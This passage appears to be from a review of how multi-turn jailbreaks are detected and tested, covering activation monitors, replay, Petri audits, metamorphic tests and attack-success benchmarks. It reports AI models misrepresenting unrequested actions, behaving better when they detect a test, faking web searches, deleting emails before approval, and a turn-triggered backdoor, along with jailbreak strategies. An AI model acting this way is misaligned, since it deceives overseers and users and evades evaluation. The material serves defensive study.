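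### Raising the alarm a turn ahead

*SafeDream* predicts whether the chatbot will eventually give a harmful reply. An early alarm counts as a success, and the main measure is the lead, the number of turns from the alarm to that reply. The system has two parts, the running sum from the previous section and a forecast.

To make the forecast, SafeDream compresses the internal state of the chatbot, here the open model Qwen2.5-7B, to 69 numbers. A small network has learned how these numbers tend to change after another user message. When the running sum is high but still below the alarm threshold, SafeDream simulates the next three turns eight times with messages sampled from known attacks and eight times with harmless ones. The simulations use only the numbers and generate no text. If the simulated attacks lead to much more risk than the harmless continuations, SafeDream raises the alarm at once.

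The average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 turns on three test sets, with false alarms on 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations about the same topics. On the largest set, removing the forecast cut the lead from 1.11 turns to 0.53. Simulating only attacks, with no harmless futures for comparison, raised false alarms from 7.9% to 25.6%, because harmless conversations look more dangerous when the detector assumes that the user is about to attack.

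SafeDream checks each turn before the chatbot writes its reply, so an alarm with a lead of zero would prevent the first harmful reply. An alarm one turn earlier gives the operator a margin for error, but it also means refusing someone who has not yet received anything harmful. TurnGate's scoring would count that earlier alarm as premature. Which scoring is better depends on the service. For example, an operator worried about weapons may accept early refusals that a tutoring company would not.

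The lead also depends on what counts as a harmful reply. Three classifiers judged each reply, and the figures above require two of them to agree. If one is enough, the average lead on the largest set is −1.53 turns, so the alarm comes about a turn and a half too late on average. If all three must agree, the lead is 1.54 turns. The published formula also averages over all attacks but doesn't specify a detection turn for the 11% of attacks on this set that SafeDream missed.

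### Reading the model's internal activity

The internal state SafeDream uses is the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing text. If the model detects a danger that the wording hides, the activations might show it.

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) looked for such a signal in three open models under three kinds of automated attack. They recorded activations at the end of the user's message and subtracted the average for harmless conversations from the average for harmful ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, and they scored each new conversation by how far it lies along that direction.

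The scores separated harmful from harmless conversations better in later turns than in early ones. Separation generally got worse when the researchers removed the earlier turns from the model's input or packed the whole conversation into a single message. A direction learned from one kind of attack worked unevenly on other kinds, so a detector built this way would need varied training data.

Husieva and Alvarez also compared the harmfulness direction with one that separates successful attacks from failed ones, and found the two only weakly aligned. They conclude that these attacks don't work by preventing the model from detecting harm. The model may detect that a request is harmful and comply anyway. The measurements fit this explanation, but the study didn't test it by changing activations and checking whether the replies changed. As the researchers acknowledge, later messages in an attack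 may also be more explicit, which would itself make them easier to separate.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, turned a similar measurement into a working monitor for agents, called DART. It records the activation $v_0$ after the system instructions and $v_i$ after each new piece of text, such as a user message or a tool result. With $d$ for the harmful direction, the score is

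$$A_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (v_i - v_{i-1}) \cdot d = (v_t - v_0) \cdot d .$$

The intermediate activations cancel, so the score depends only on the model's starting and current activations. Earlier turns still affect the score because the current activation reflects all the text in the model's input. The score can therefore fall again after a harmless message, and compaction would change it by replacing text in the input.

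Ordinary work also moves an agent along $d$, and over a long task this drift can hide the effect of one harmful instruction. The researchers corrected $d$ by removing the main directions in which harmless runs vary. In a test where on average about two of seven pieces of text contained an attack, DART caught 7% to 40% of attacks across six models before the correction and 60% to 85% after it, with no false alarms. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have included only about 40 harmless runs per model, so the true false-positive rate could still be several percent.

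In a second test, every user message advanced the attack. DART caught all the attacks, with false alarms on 0% to 28% of harmless runs, depending on the model. After each alarm, it added a warning to the agent's input, but a quarter of the attacks still ended without a refusal.

A company that rents a hosted chatbot usually can't use SafeDream or DART, because the provider's interface returns text but not the model's activations. Detectors based on gradients, the subject of *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), also need access to the model's internals. The provider can run detectors like these itself, as Anthropic does with its probe, but the customer then has to rely on the provider's choice of thresholds and topics.

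A customer could instead run an open model alongside the hosted chatbot and have it process the same transcript. Wang and colleagues cite TRACES, which uses a separate observer model in this way. But the observer's activations show how the observer processes the conversation, and the hosted chatbot may be closer to complying than the observer is, or further from it. A customer that hosts its own chatbot can read the chatbot's activations directly, but has to fit the detector again whenever it replaces the chatbot, because SafeDream reads a layer chosen for one model and DART needs a new direction for each model. DeepContext, the hierarchical transformer and TurnGate need only text.

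### What an investigator can see after an alarm

An operator who is about to suspend a user needs some way to find out whether the alarm was right. The five detectors provide different evidence:

| Detector | Available after an alarm | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | A risk score for each turn; the hidden state | Which message raised the score |
| Hu and colleagues' transformer | One score; attention weights for messages and tokens | Whether the heavily weighted passages look suspicious |
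| TurnGate | The turn and the withheld reply | Whether that reply would have completed something harmful |
| SafeDream | Risk scores, the running sum and the simulated futures | Which turns raised the sum |
| DART | How much each piece of text added to the score | Whether the largest contributor contains a harmful instruction |

Reviewers have the most specific question to answer with TurnGate, because a chemist can read the withheld reply and judge what it adds. But TurnGate outputs only "pass" or "block", so the chemist has to work out the harmful goal and which earlier turns matter. An early alarm from SafeDream is harder to check, because the chatbot hasn't written the harmful reply that SafeDream predicted.

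DART's contributions add up exactly to its score. In the test with scattered attacks, the largest contribution came from a planted instruction 78% to 83% of the time on five of the six models, against 22% to 30% by chance. The text with the largest contribution is a useful place for a reviewer to start reading, though it is the wrong text about one time in five.

Attention weights are weaker evidence. Hu and colleagues found that the first three messages got about 40% of the weight in harmless conversations, while in jailbreaks, later messages got more. They interpret this as a learned sensitivity to escalation. However, a heavy weight on a message doesn't establish that it caused the alarm. The pattern could also come partly from length, because conversations needed only four messages to be included in the sample, and short conversations have few later messages to put weight on.

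DeepContext's hidden state should not replace text logs, though Albrethsen and colleagues present it as a compact audit trail that could spare companies from storing and reviewing huge logs. The hidden state is a list of 2,048 unlabelled numbers. An investigator can't tell from them what the user asked for, and so can't tell a correct alarm from a false one. The same paper proposes adding explicit rules later to provide precise audit trails, which is the kind of record SpecGuard already keeps.

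If the operator has saved the transcript, an investigator can remove one turn and run the detector again. If removing turn two brings the score below the threshold, that turn contributed to the alarm. This is easy with DeepContext and the hierarchical transformer. With SafeDream or DART, the investigator also needs the exact version of the chatbot that was running, because a different version would produce different activations from the same words.

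## The case for testing with whole conversations before release

A conversation monitor works only once someone is already talking to the chatbot. A developer who first tests the model with whole conversations may find a history-dependent failure while there is still time to retrain the model or postpone the release. The developer needs realistic conversations and an oracle that distinguishes bad replies from good ones. The conversations can come from fixed scripts, replays of real conversations, language models that play the user, or human testers.

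### Fixed scripts

A fixed script is a list of user messages that a program sends in order, whatever the chatbot replies. Scripts take little effort to run after every change, and they suit failures that have already happened. The bank could turn its customer's seven messages about the withdrawal fee into a script within minutes. OpenAI built tests from incidents with a long-running model whose internal use it had paused, and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. It also recommends that tests run as long as the real tasks do.

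A script stops making sense once the chatbot gives an answer its author didn't expect. Suppose the old chatbot quoted a fee on turn two, so the script's third message is "But your branch manager said that fee doesn't apply". If the new version asks for an account number on turn two instead, the customer is now arguing about a fee that nobody has mentioned, and the rest of the script tests how the chatbot handles a confused customer. The test may still pass, because the chatbot never states a wrong fee.

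Scripts are also a poor test of deliberate escalation. An attacker reads each refusal and tries something else, while a script repeats messages that worked on an older model. If the new model resists them, the developer learns only that it resists those particular messages.

### Replaying real conversations

A tester can keep the history coherent by leaving the chatbot's earlier replies unchanged as well as the user's messages. In a replay, the tester cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Real conversations contain subjects and habits that no script writer would think of. To reproduce a failure like the one in Yue's inbox, the tester has to save the exact input the model received, including any summary, because the full transcript contains the instruction that was missing from that input.

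In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave, drawing on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates measured after release. Some kinds had become more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. For 13 of these changes, replay could be compared with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did for 7.

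The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. But for GPT-5.4, replay did only about as well as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, and it came closer for just 11 of the 20 kinds. Replay's worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2.

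A replayed history contains the old model's replies, so a new model that would have refused on turn two may be given a conversation in which the old model has already helped. This could make the new model more likely to go on helping. Williams and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. The rates for the two sets differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest forecasting errors came from differences between the test setup and the live service, which engineers can probably reduce.

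The harder problem is that the test ends with the new model's reply, so nobody responds to it. Williams and colleagues call their method a single-turn approximation, and say that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. That is plausible for common misbehaviour that shows up in a single reply, but it gives little reassurance about gradual escalation, where the attacker bases turn five on the new model's answer on turn four.

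Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses human attackers and targeted tests for such behaviour. Testers can partly get around this by starting from conversations that have already gone wrong. Anthropic takes real conversations in which users discussed suicide or self-harm and has Claude continue them, to see whether it can correct course.

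Few outsiders have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still useful for someone who would otherwise have no estimate.

Agents are harder to replay, because the files and websites they used have changed since, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. In a test with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tool results. A third model compared each simulated continuation with the real one and judged which was real. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only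 network access, the third model's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

### Language models that play the user

A simulated user can respond to each reply, so the conversation stays coherent when the chatbot does something unexpected. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an "auditor" model plays the user. It works from a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction, and also makes up the results of any tools that the tested model calls. A judge model then scores the finished transcript for behaviour such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

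Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) covered 14 models with 111 seed instructions, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every instruction once, which gave 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judges from different companies scored every transcript. Grok 4 stood out for repeatedly taking actions nobody had requested and misrepresenting them when the auditor asked. A test that stopped after the action would have missed the deception.

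Many models can detect when they are in a test, and may behave better because of it. Petri 2.0 therefore has a classifier that checks each message from the auditor and flags any that seem implausible for rewriting. Anthropic also revised the scenarios. Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models said that they were in a test. However, several models also took less unrequested action. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic found that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more mundane material, so some models overlooked them. Fewer failures after such a change may only mean that models are missing more of the opportunities to misbehave.

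Even with these changes, the conversations are often easy to recognise as tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that Petri transcripts from audits of cheating on programming tasks could pass for real ones 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% when the auditor had real system instructions, tool definitions and code to work with. Even the higher figure is well below OpenAI's 49.5%, but OpenAI's simulator only had to continue a real conversation, while Petri's auditor has to invent one. The rate of cheating did not change significantly when the audits became more realistic, which suggests that the less realistic ones had not missed much of it.

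Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so that Petri's results will seem neutral. This was sensible, since Claude Opus 4.5 had tied for first in Anthropic's own comparison and was one of the three judges. An add-on called Dish now lets a tester audit an agent inside the software the agent runs in when in production. According to Meridian Labs, the agent gets its real system instructions and tools, and the auditor interacts with it as a human user would.

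To test how a chatbot treats ordinary customers, a developer needs simulated customers who behave like them, but language models are too pleasant when they play customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. Telling a simulator to be difficult only partly solves the problem. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a Google study in which simulated shoppers were told to quit if they became too annoyed, but still differed noticeably from real shoppers. It also cites RealUserSim, where the same instruction produced very different behaviour depending on which model played the user.

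*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones, so a tester can't correct the success rate by subtracting a fixed amount. With human users from the United States, the agents' success rates were fairly close, at 39.0% on the moderately difficult tasks and 30.8% on the hardest.

Simulated users can also break the rules of the test. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scored the user separately from the agent and found that in nearly a quarter of successful runs, the simulated user violated its own instructions. If the user gives away information that the agent was supposed to ask for, the agent can pass without showing that it would have asked.

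These faults matter less when the aim is to find out whether a failure is possible. An auditor that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions has found a real weakness, however odd the conversation was. But an odd conversation is very weak evidence of how often users will encounter the problem.

### Human testers

Human testers can be inventive and persistent in ways the simulators above were not, and they can try languages and local references that a test designer does not know. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) ran a challenge to break chatbots' defences and compiled 1,364 adversarial conversations in Italian, including some in which the harmful aim emerged gradually. Human testers also found the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

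Human testers' time is expensive, and they can't repeat a conversation exactly after the developer changes the model. They also tend to stop when they succeed or get bored, so their results depend on their effort as much as on the chatbot. A healthy tester who pretends to be ill for an afternoon will not reproduce months of conversations between a companion chatbot and someone who is ill. A replay can use such a history if the user has agreed to share it, but it shows only the chatbot's next reply.

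### Deciding what counts as a failure

A written policy is the easiest oracle to defend. If a bank's price list gives the fee, or the user has said that nothing may be deleted before approval, a program can compare the chatbot's answer or action with the rule. The rule has to cover the steps the chatbot takes as well as the result. An agent that deletes emails a turn before the user approves has failed, even if they are exactly the emails the user would have approved deleting.

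No program can check "be supportive without encouraging a delusion" in this way, so developers give the transcript to a model judge with written criteria. Anthropic's guidance on designing such tests recommends splitting a broad quality into narrower ones that the judge can mark as pass or fail, and including cases of different severity. The judge might check separately whether the companion chatbot made a medical promise and whether it discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. A reviewer can then disagree with one answer without discarding the whole score.

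A judge needs to read more than the last reply, because the user's messages after a bad reply may contain the best evidence that something went wrong. OpenAI uses model judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, then assess whether the chatbot did anything to cause it. This method would work badly with simulated users, because they seldom show frustration.

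Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so comparing the two sets of results may not reveal the graders' mistakes. If a grader consistently overlooks one kind of deception, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while both are far too low. The match shows that the replay resembled the live service, but people have to read a sample of the conversations to find out whether the labels are right.

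### Comparing replies across different histories

A metamorphic test avoids some of this difficulty by comparing replies with each other. The bank's tester asks about the withdrawal fee in a new conversation, after some small talk, and after seven turns of insistence. None of these histories should change the fee, so if the answers differ, the tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the correct fee.

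*MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) automated this for conversations made up of factual questions. The researchers started with 500 dialogues about short stories, containing 7,983 questions. Their program shuffled, removed or repeated questions, or combined these changes. The questions often depended on earlier ones, as when "How old is he?" follows a question about Alex. After a shuffle, it may follow a question about Bob, and the right answer may change.

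The program must therefore check whether the new history has changed the question's meaning. For each history, a language model rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own, then answers the rewritten version. The program converts the two rewritten questions into vectors and measures their similarity, does the same for the two answers, and averages the two similarities. If the average is at least 0.8, the program treats the meaning as unchanged.

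It then applies four rules to the replies of the chatbot under test:

| Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reply after a changed history that keeps the meaning, against the original answer | Similar |
| Reply after a changed history that alters the meaning, against the original answer | Different |
| All replies to one question under histories that keep its meaning | Similar to each other |
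| Replies under histories that keep the meaning, against replies under histories that alter it | Different |

Guo and colleagues tested eight models, from a small version of Qwen2 to GPT-5. GPT-5 answered 5.8% of the questions wrongly in the original order but failed 20.7% of the checks on altered dialogues. More than a third of those failures came from dialogues that an ordinary test would have passed, because GPT-5 had originally answered every question in them correctly.

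MORTAR found 51% more suspected bugs per dialogue than the best method that alters one question at a time, for instance by adding typing errors. This was mostly because it made more checks in each dialogue, about 16 compared with 12. Its reports were also more reliable. When two of the researchers examined 120 reports from each method, 75.8% of MORTAR's counted as real bugs, compared with 60.8% of the other method's. If those shares apply to all the reports, MORTAR found nearly 90% more real bugs per dialogue. The 75.8% may be somewhat too high, because a report counted as false only if both researchers agreed it was.

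The rules that expect a different reply are less reliable than the others, because the correct reply may be the same. Alex and Bob may be the same age, and two quite different questions can both have "yes" as the correct answer. Removing the second rule in the table cut the number of bugs reported for GPT-5 by 43%, so much of GPT-5's apparent failure rate depends on that rule. The meaning check also compares only the earlier questions, not the chatbot's answers. A wrong answer on turn two may therefore change the later replies, even though the program treats the two histories as equivalent.

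MORTAR covers only questions with a single factual answer, and none of its tests concern safety. The same approach can test safety if someone can say which changes to the conversation history shouldn't affect the reply. For example, small talk about football shouldn't affect whether a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, but a user's remark that she takes a blood thinner should change the advice about her headache. Because replies vary at random, the tester has to run each history many times and compare how often each kind of reply occurs. A chatbot that always gives the same wrong fee will pass, so the bank still needs to check the answers against its price list.

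### Fifteen models, one prompt or several turns

In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a comparison of 15 closed commercial models tested with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The attackers could adapt to each reply, for example by reframing a request after a refusal. The table shows nine of the models, starting with the one that did worst in the multi-turn tests. The single-prompt figures for the Nova models are calculated from the differences that Conley and Chang report.

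| Model | Attack success rate, single prompt | Attack success rate, several turns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

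The ranking changes a great deal. Nova 2 Lite ranks twelfth of the 15 with single prompts and first over several turns. A buyer who looked only at single prompts would strongly prefer Gemini 3 Pro to Nova Lite, but the multi-turn results favour Nova Lite by nearly as wide a margin. GPT-5.4 looks nearly as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 in the first column, but its multi-turn rate is more than twice as high.

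Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it replies, was associated with a fall of 45 percentage points in the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok, although Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly reported that reasoning made Grok more vulnerable. A test result therefore applies only to the settings the tester used. For example, Anthropic ran Claude and OpenAI's models with reasoning off in its published Petri comparison, to see more varied behaviour.

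The type of attack made less difference on average than the choice of model. Average success rates for the five strategies ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role play. Within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between the two columns is due to the conversation history. Conley and Chang don't report matching each single prompt with a conversation that pursues the same harmful goal, and the two sets use different attack methods. The Nova models may have done better over several turns because those attacks happened to suit them. An attacker with several turns also gets several attempts, which could raise the success rate even if the earlier turns had no influence on the later ones.

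Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers conclude that models are unsafe without extra protection. This is a reason to want an independent repetition of the study, but it does not easily explain why three models improved, an awkward result for a company selling protection against multi-turn attacks. The study tested the models without the filters that many products add. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that such guardrails reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Conley and Chang also acknowledge that they deliberately selected difficult prompts, so the percentages don't estimate how often real users cause harm, and that they took the success labels from Cisco's existing pipeline without checking them again.

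### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs 300 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the conversations are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a result this clean would happen only one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.01.$$

A chatbot that completes 300 test conversations without a failure could still fail in about 1% of conversations, which is 1,000 failures a day on a service with 100,000 daily conversations. The upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of failure-free test conversations, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them and a bound of one in 200,000 takes about 600,000. The bound applies only to conversations like the ones in the test, so running one script 300 times gives a bound only for that script.

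The developer can't get to 300 by counting the turns in 30 conversations of ten turns each. The turns share a user, a subject and a history. A chatbot that has accepted a false claim about the fee on turn four will probably repeat it on turn five, while one that has firmly rejected the claim will probably go on rejecting it. Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of two turns in the same conversation. For $N$ turns in conversations of $m$ turns each, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise failure rate is about

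$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 300 turns, $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the effective sample size is 81. If $\rho$ is 1, meaning that each conversation is either entirely good or entirely bad, it is 30, and 30 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

Conley and Chang calculate Cisco's margins of error as if each attack were a separate trial, although each model faced on average about 466 attacks in 97 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. For GPT-5.4's rate of 24.7%, 466 independent trials give a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, and 97 give nearly 9. The right figure probably lies in between. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite is far too large for the choice of margin to matter. Nova 2 Lite's lead of 3.3 points over Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance even if every attack were independent.

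The same caution applies to Petri. For each model, three judges scored 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores. But the transcripts cover only 181 scenarios, and scoring a transcript three times shows no more of the tested model's behaviour than scoring it once.

Some risks can also appear only in later turns. Thirty conversations of ten turns test the tenth turn only 30 times and the eleventh not at all. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained open models to behave normally for eight turns and misbehave from the ninth, whatever the user writes, so no number of eight-turn tests would reveal the misbehaviour. With a fixed budget, running longer tests means running fewer of them, which loosens the bound on the failure rate. One reasonable compromise is to run many conversations of ordinary length and fewer at the maximum length the product allows, and to report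 the two failure rates separately.

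## Does the history cause the failure, or do repeated attempts?

On most of Cisco's 15 models, attacks over several turns succeeded more often than single prompts, but each extra turn also gives the attacker another chance. If the extra chances explain the difference, developers can find the weakness by sending the same message many times in new conversations, and operators can make attacks harder by limiting how often one person may try. If the earlier turns change how the model responds, that test may miss the weakness even after a thousand tries, and a limit would do little because one conversation may be enough for an attack to succeed.

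Suppose a forbidden request succeeds 10% of the time in a new conversation. The chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

If each message has an independent 10% chance of causing a failure, five messages have a 41% chance of causing at least one. A tester who measures 10% for single messages and 41% for five-turn conversations might therefore wrongly attribute the increase to the conversation history rather than the extra attempts.

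Repeating the same message five times can't succeed for more than 41% of requests here, and it will often succeed for fewer. If one request in ten always works and the other nine never do, the average success rate for a single try is again 10%, but five tries also succeed for only 10% of requests. So if a five-turn attack succeeds for 60% of requests, something besides repetition must be contributing.

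The effect of limiting tries depends on how likely each try is to succeed. If the chance is 10%, someone with 20 tries a day has an 88% chance of succeeding on the first day. If it is 0.1%, the same person needs about 690 tries, or five weeks, to have a 50% chance of succeeding.

The attacker may also learn from each refusal and write a better message next time. The fifth message may therefore be stronger than the first, even if the model would respond to it the same way in a new conversation.

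### How to tell the explanations apart

A tester can compare one five-turn conversation with five new one-turn conversations, using the same requests and judge. If the success rates match, the earlier turns only provide extra tries. If the five-turn conversation succeeds more often, either the history has changed the model's behaviour or the attacker has learned from the replies. To find out which, the tester can let the attacker read all the earlier replies but send each new message to a chatbot with an empty history. The one-turn conversations might instead succeed more often, for instance because a model that has just refused tends to keep refusing.

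A more direct test sends the same last message many times with its history and many times without it. A message like "go on" means nothing by itself, so the tester has to rewrite it to make sense alone, as MORTAR does with questions. The tester also has to rerun the version with the history. Suppose a message fails 10% of the time regardless of the history, and the tester collects only conversations in which it failed. The recorded failure rate with the history is then 100% because of how the conversations were selected, while the rate without it is 10%, so the history wrongly appears to have a large effect. Rerunning both versions would give about 10% for each.

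Finally, the tester can replace the earlier turns with harmless filler of the same length. Here are some possible failure rates for one last message:

| Alone | After harmless filler | After the real history | Likely explanation |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | The history has no effect; more failures in long conversations come from extra tries |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | Length |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | The content of the earlier turns |
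| 10% | 20% | 30% | Length and content |

Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment came close to directly testing whether the history or repeated attempts cause the failure. The agent deleted emails only after compaction. It had the same number of tries before and after compaction, so repetition can't explain the difference.

### How much an attacker gains from extra tries

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much five published multi-turn attack methods depend on the number of tries. They used 159 harmful requests and four models. First they ran each method with its original settings and up to 50 interactions with the chatbot per request. Then they allowed at most ten interactions, with no more than three retries of any turn and no fresh start after a failure.

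The smaller budget cost three of the methods between 20 and 29 percentage points on average across the four models. The other two hardly changed. Individual results ranged from a gain of 5.0 points to a loss of 35.9. The researchers also checked how much the results depended on the judge, by counting an attack as successful only if three different judges agreed. These are the attack success rates on GPT-5:

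| Attack method | Up to 50 interactions, method's own judge | Up to 10, method's own judge | Up to 50, three judges agree | Up to 10, three judges agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

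CoA falls from first place to third, and Crescendo rises from last to second. For CoA and FITD, the choice of judge matters even more than the budget, so a high published success rate may be due more to a lenient judge than to the chatbot.

The extra interactions also helped less than independent tries would have. If ActorBreaker's 15.1% came from ten independent tries, 50 tries would give $1 - 0.849^5 \approx 56\%$, but the measured rate was 35.2%. Some requests are probably much harder than others, and the attack may not always have used its full budget.

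Zhang and colleagues kept the budget fixed and replaced one component of an attack at a time. The component that writes the messages made the most difference. Rules for rewording a failed message, or for deciding when to retry and when to start again, made a moderate difference. The two methods that write each message after reading the chatbot's replies took the top two places on all four models when the budget was small and all three judges had to agree. Attackers learning from replies could explain this result, but so could a well-chosen history changing the model. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the final message on a chatbot with an empty history.

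In another test, repeating one fixed strategy with random variation in the wording eventually worked about as well as using a collection of different strategies. A whole conversation can therefore be one attempt, and a limit that counts messages only within one conversation would miss someone who keeps starting new ones.

### How much of the history an attack needs

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson found that, for successful multi-turn attacks on two Llama models, about the last half of the user's messages was enough on average to reproduce the result. This suggests that many long attacks begin with turns that the model's final reply doesn't depend on. The researchers point out that those turns may still have helped the attacker find the later messages.

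Wei and colleagues' measurement doesn't establish that the other half of the history matters. For each attack, they reran the last message alone, the last two, the last three and so on, and recorded the shortest run that worked. They ran each length once, so chance affects which length comes out as the shortest.

Suppose the history makes no difference at all, and every rerun of a five-message attack has a 20% chance of working, whatever its length. Among the attacks for which some rerun works, the average shortest length is

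$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} k \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{\,k-1}}{1 - 0.8^5} \approx 2.56 \text{ messages},$$

which is 51% of five. The researchers' own figure, from 111 successful five-message attacks, is also 51%. For two-message attacks by the same method, the calculation gives 72% and they measured 73%.

This doesn't prove that the history was irrelevant. In the imaginary case, about a third of the five-message attacks would have no successful rerun, and the measure is undefined for those. It would help to know how large that group actually was. Wei and colleagues suggest repeated reruns as future work. Twenty runs at each length would show whether the success rate rises as the history gets longer.

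### Ordinary conversations also get worse

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) found that chatbots do worse in multi-turn conversations even when nobody is attacking. Extra tries should help in that case, because they give the chatbot more chances to get the answer right.

The researchers took tasks that a model can solve from one complete message and split each into pieces. In one task, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then reveals the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, with at most one new piece per turn. As a control, the researchers also gave models all the pieces as a list in one message, to check whether the splitting itself had lost information.

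Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 90% when the model received the complete instruction at once and 65% when the information arrived over several turns. Performance fell even though the model could try an answer on every turn of a split conversation and needed only one correct answer to succeed.

The models' best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task grew a lot. Laban and Hayashi say this happens because models guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely too heavily on it. In the snowball problem, a model that answers "three hours" before it hears about the melting has that answer in its history. But the user's information is also spread over several messages, which could cause errors by itself. A tester could separate these causes by keeping the user's messages and replacing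 the model's early replies with a neutral "I see, go on".

The simulated user was a language model, but errors in the simulation put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of the conversations that people inspected. The tested models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well out of date, so the 25-point drop is not an estimate for current models. The tasks were things like programming and arithmetic, so the study shows that a conversation can make a model less competent, not that it can make a model more willing to cause harm.

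### A formula for when a conversation tips

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have a theory of how earlier text pushes a model toward harmful output. They first published a formula for a single response in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). A later version appeared in *Patterns* in October 2026, and its February preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), explains the mathematics.

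The theory treats each sentence as a vector. $B$ is the average vector of six phrases that express the desirable answer, such as "The Earth is round", and $D$ is the average of six that express the undesirable one. The vectors $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ stand for the conversation so far. A dot product such as $P_i \cdot B$ is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. After the model has written $n$ desirable sentences, the lead of the desirable answer over the undesirable one is proportional to

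$$\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\, e^{P_i \cdot B/T} \;-\; n\,(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\, e^{B \cdot B/T}.$$

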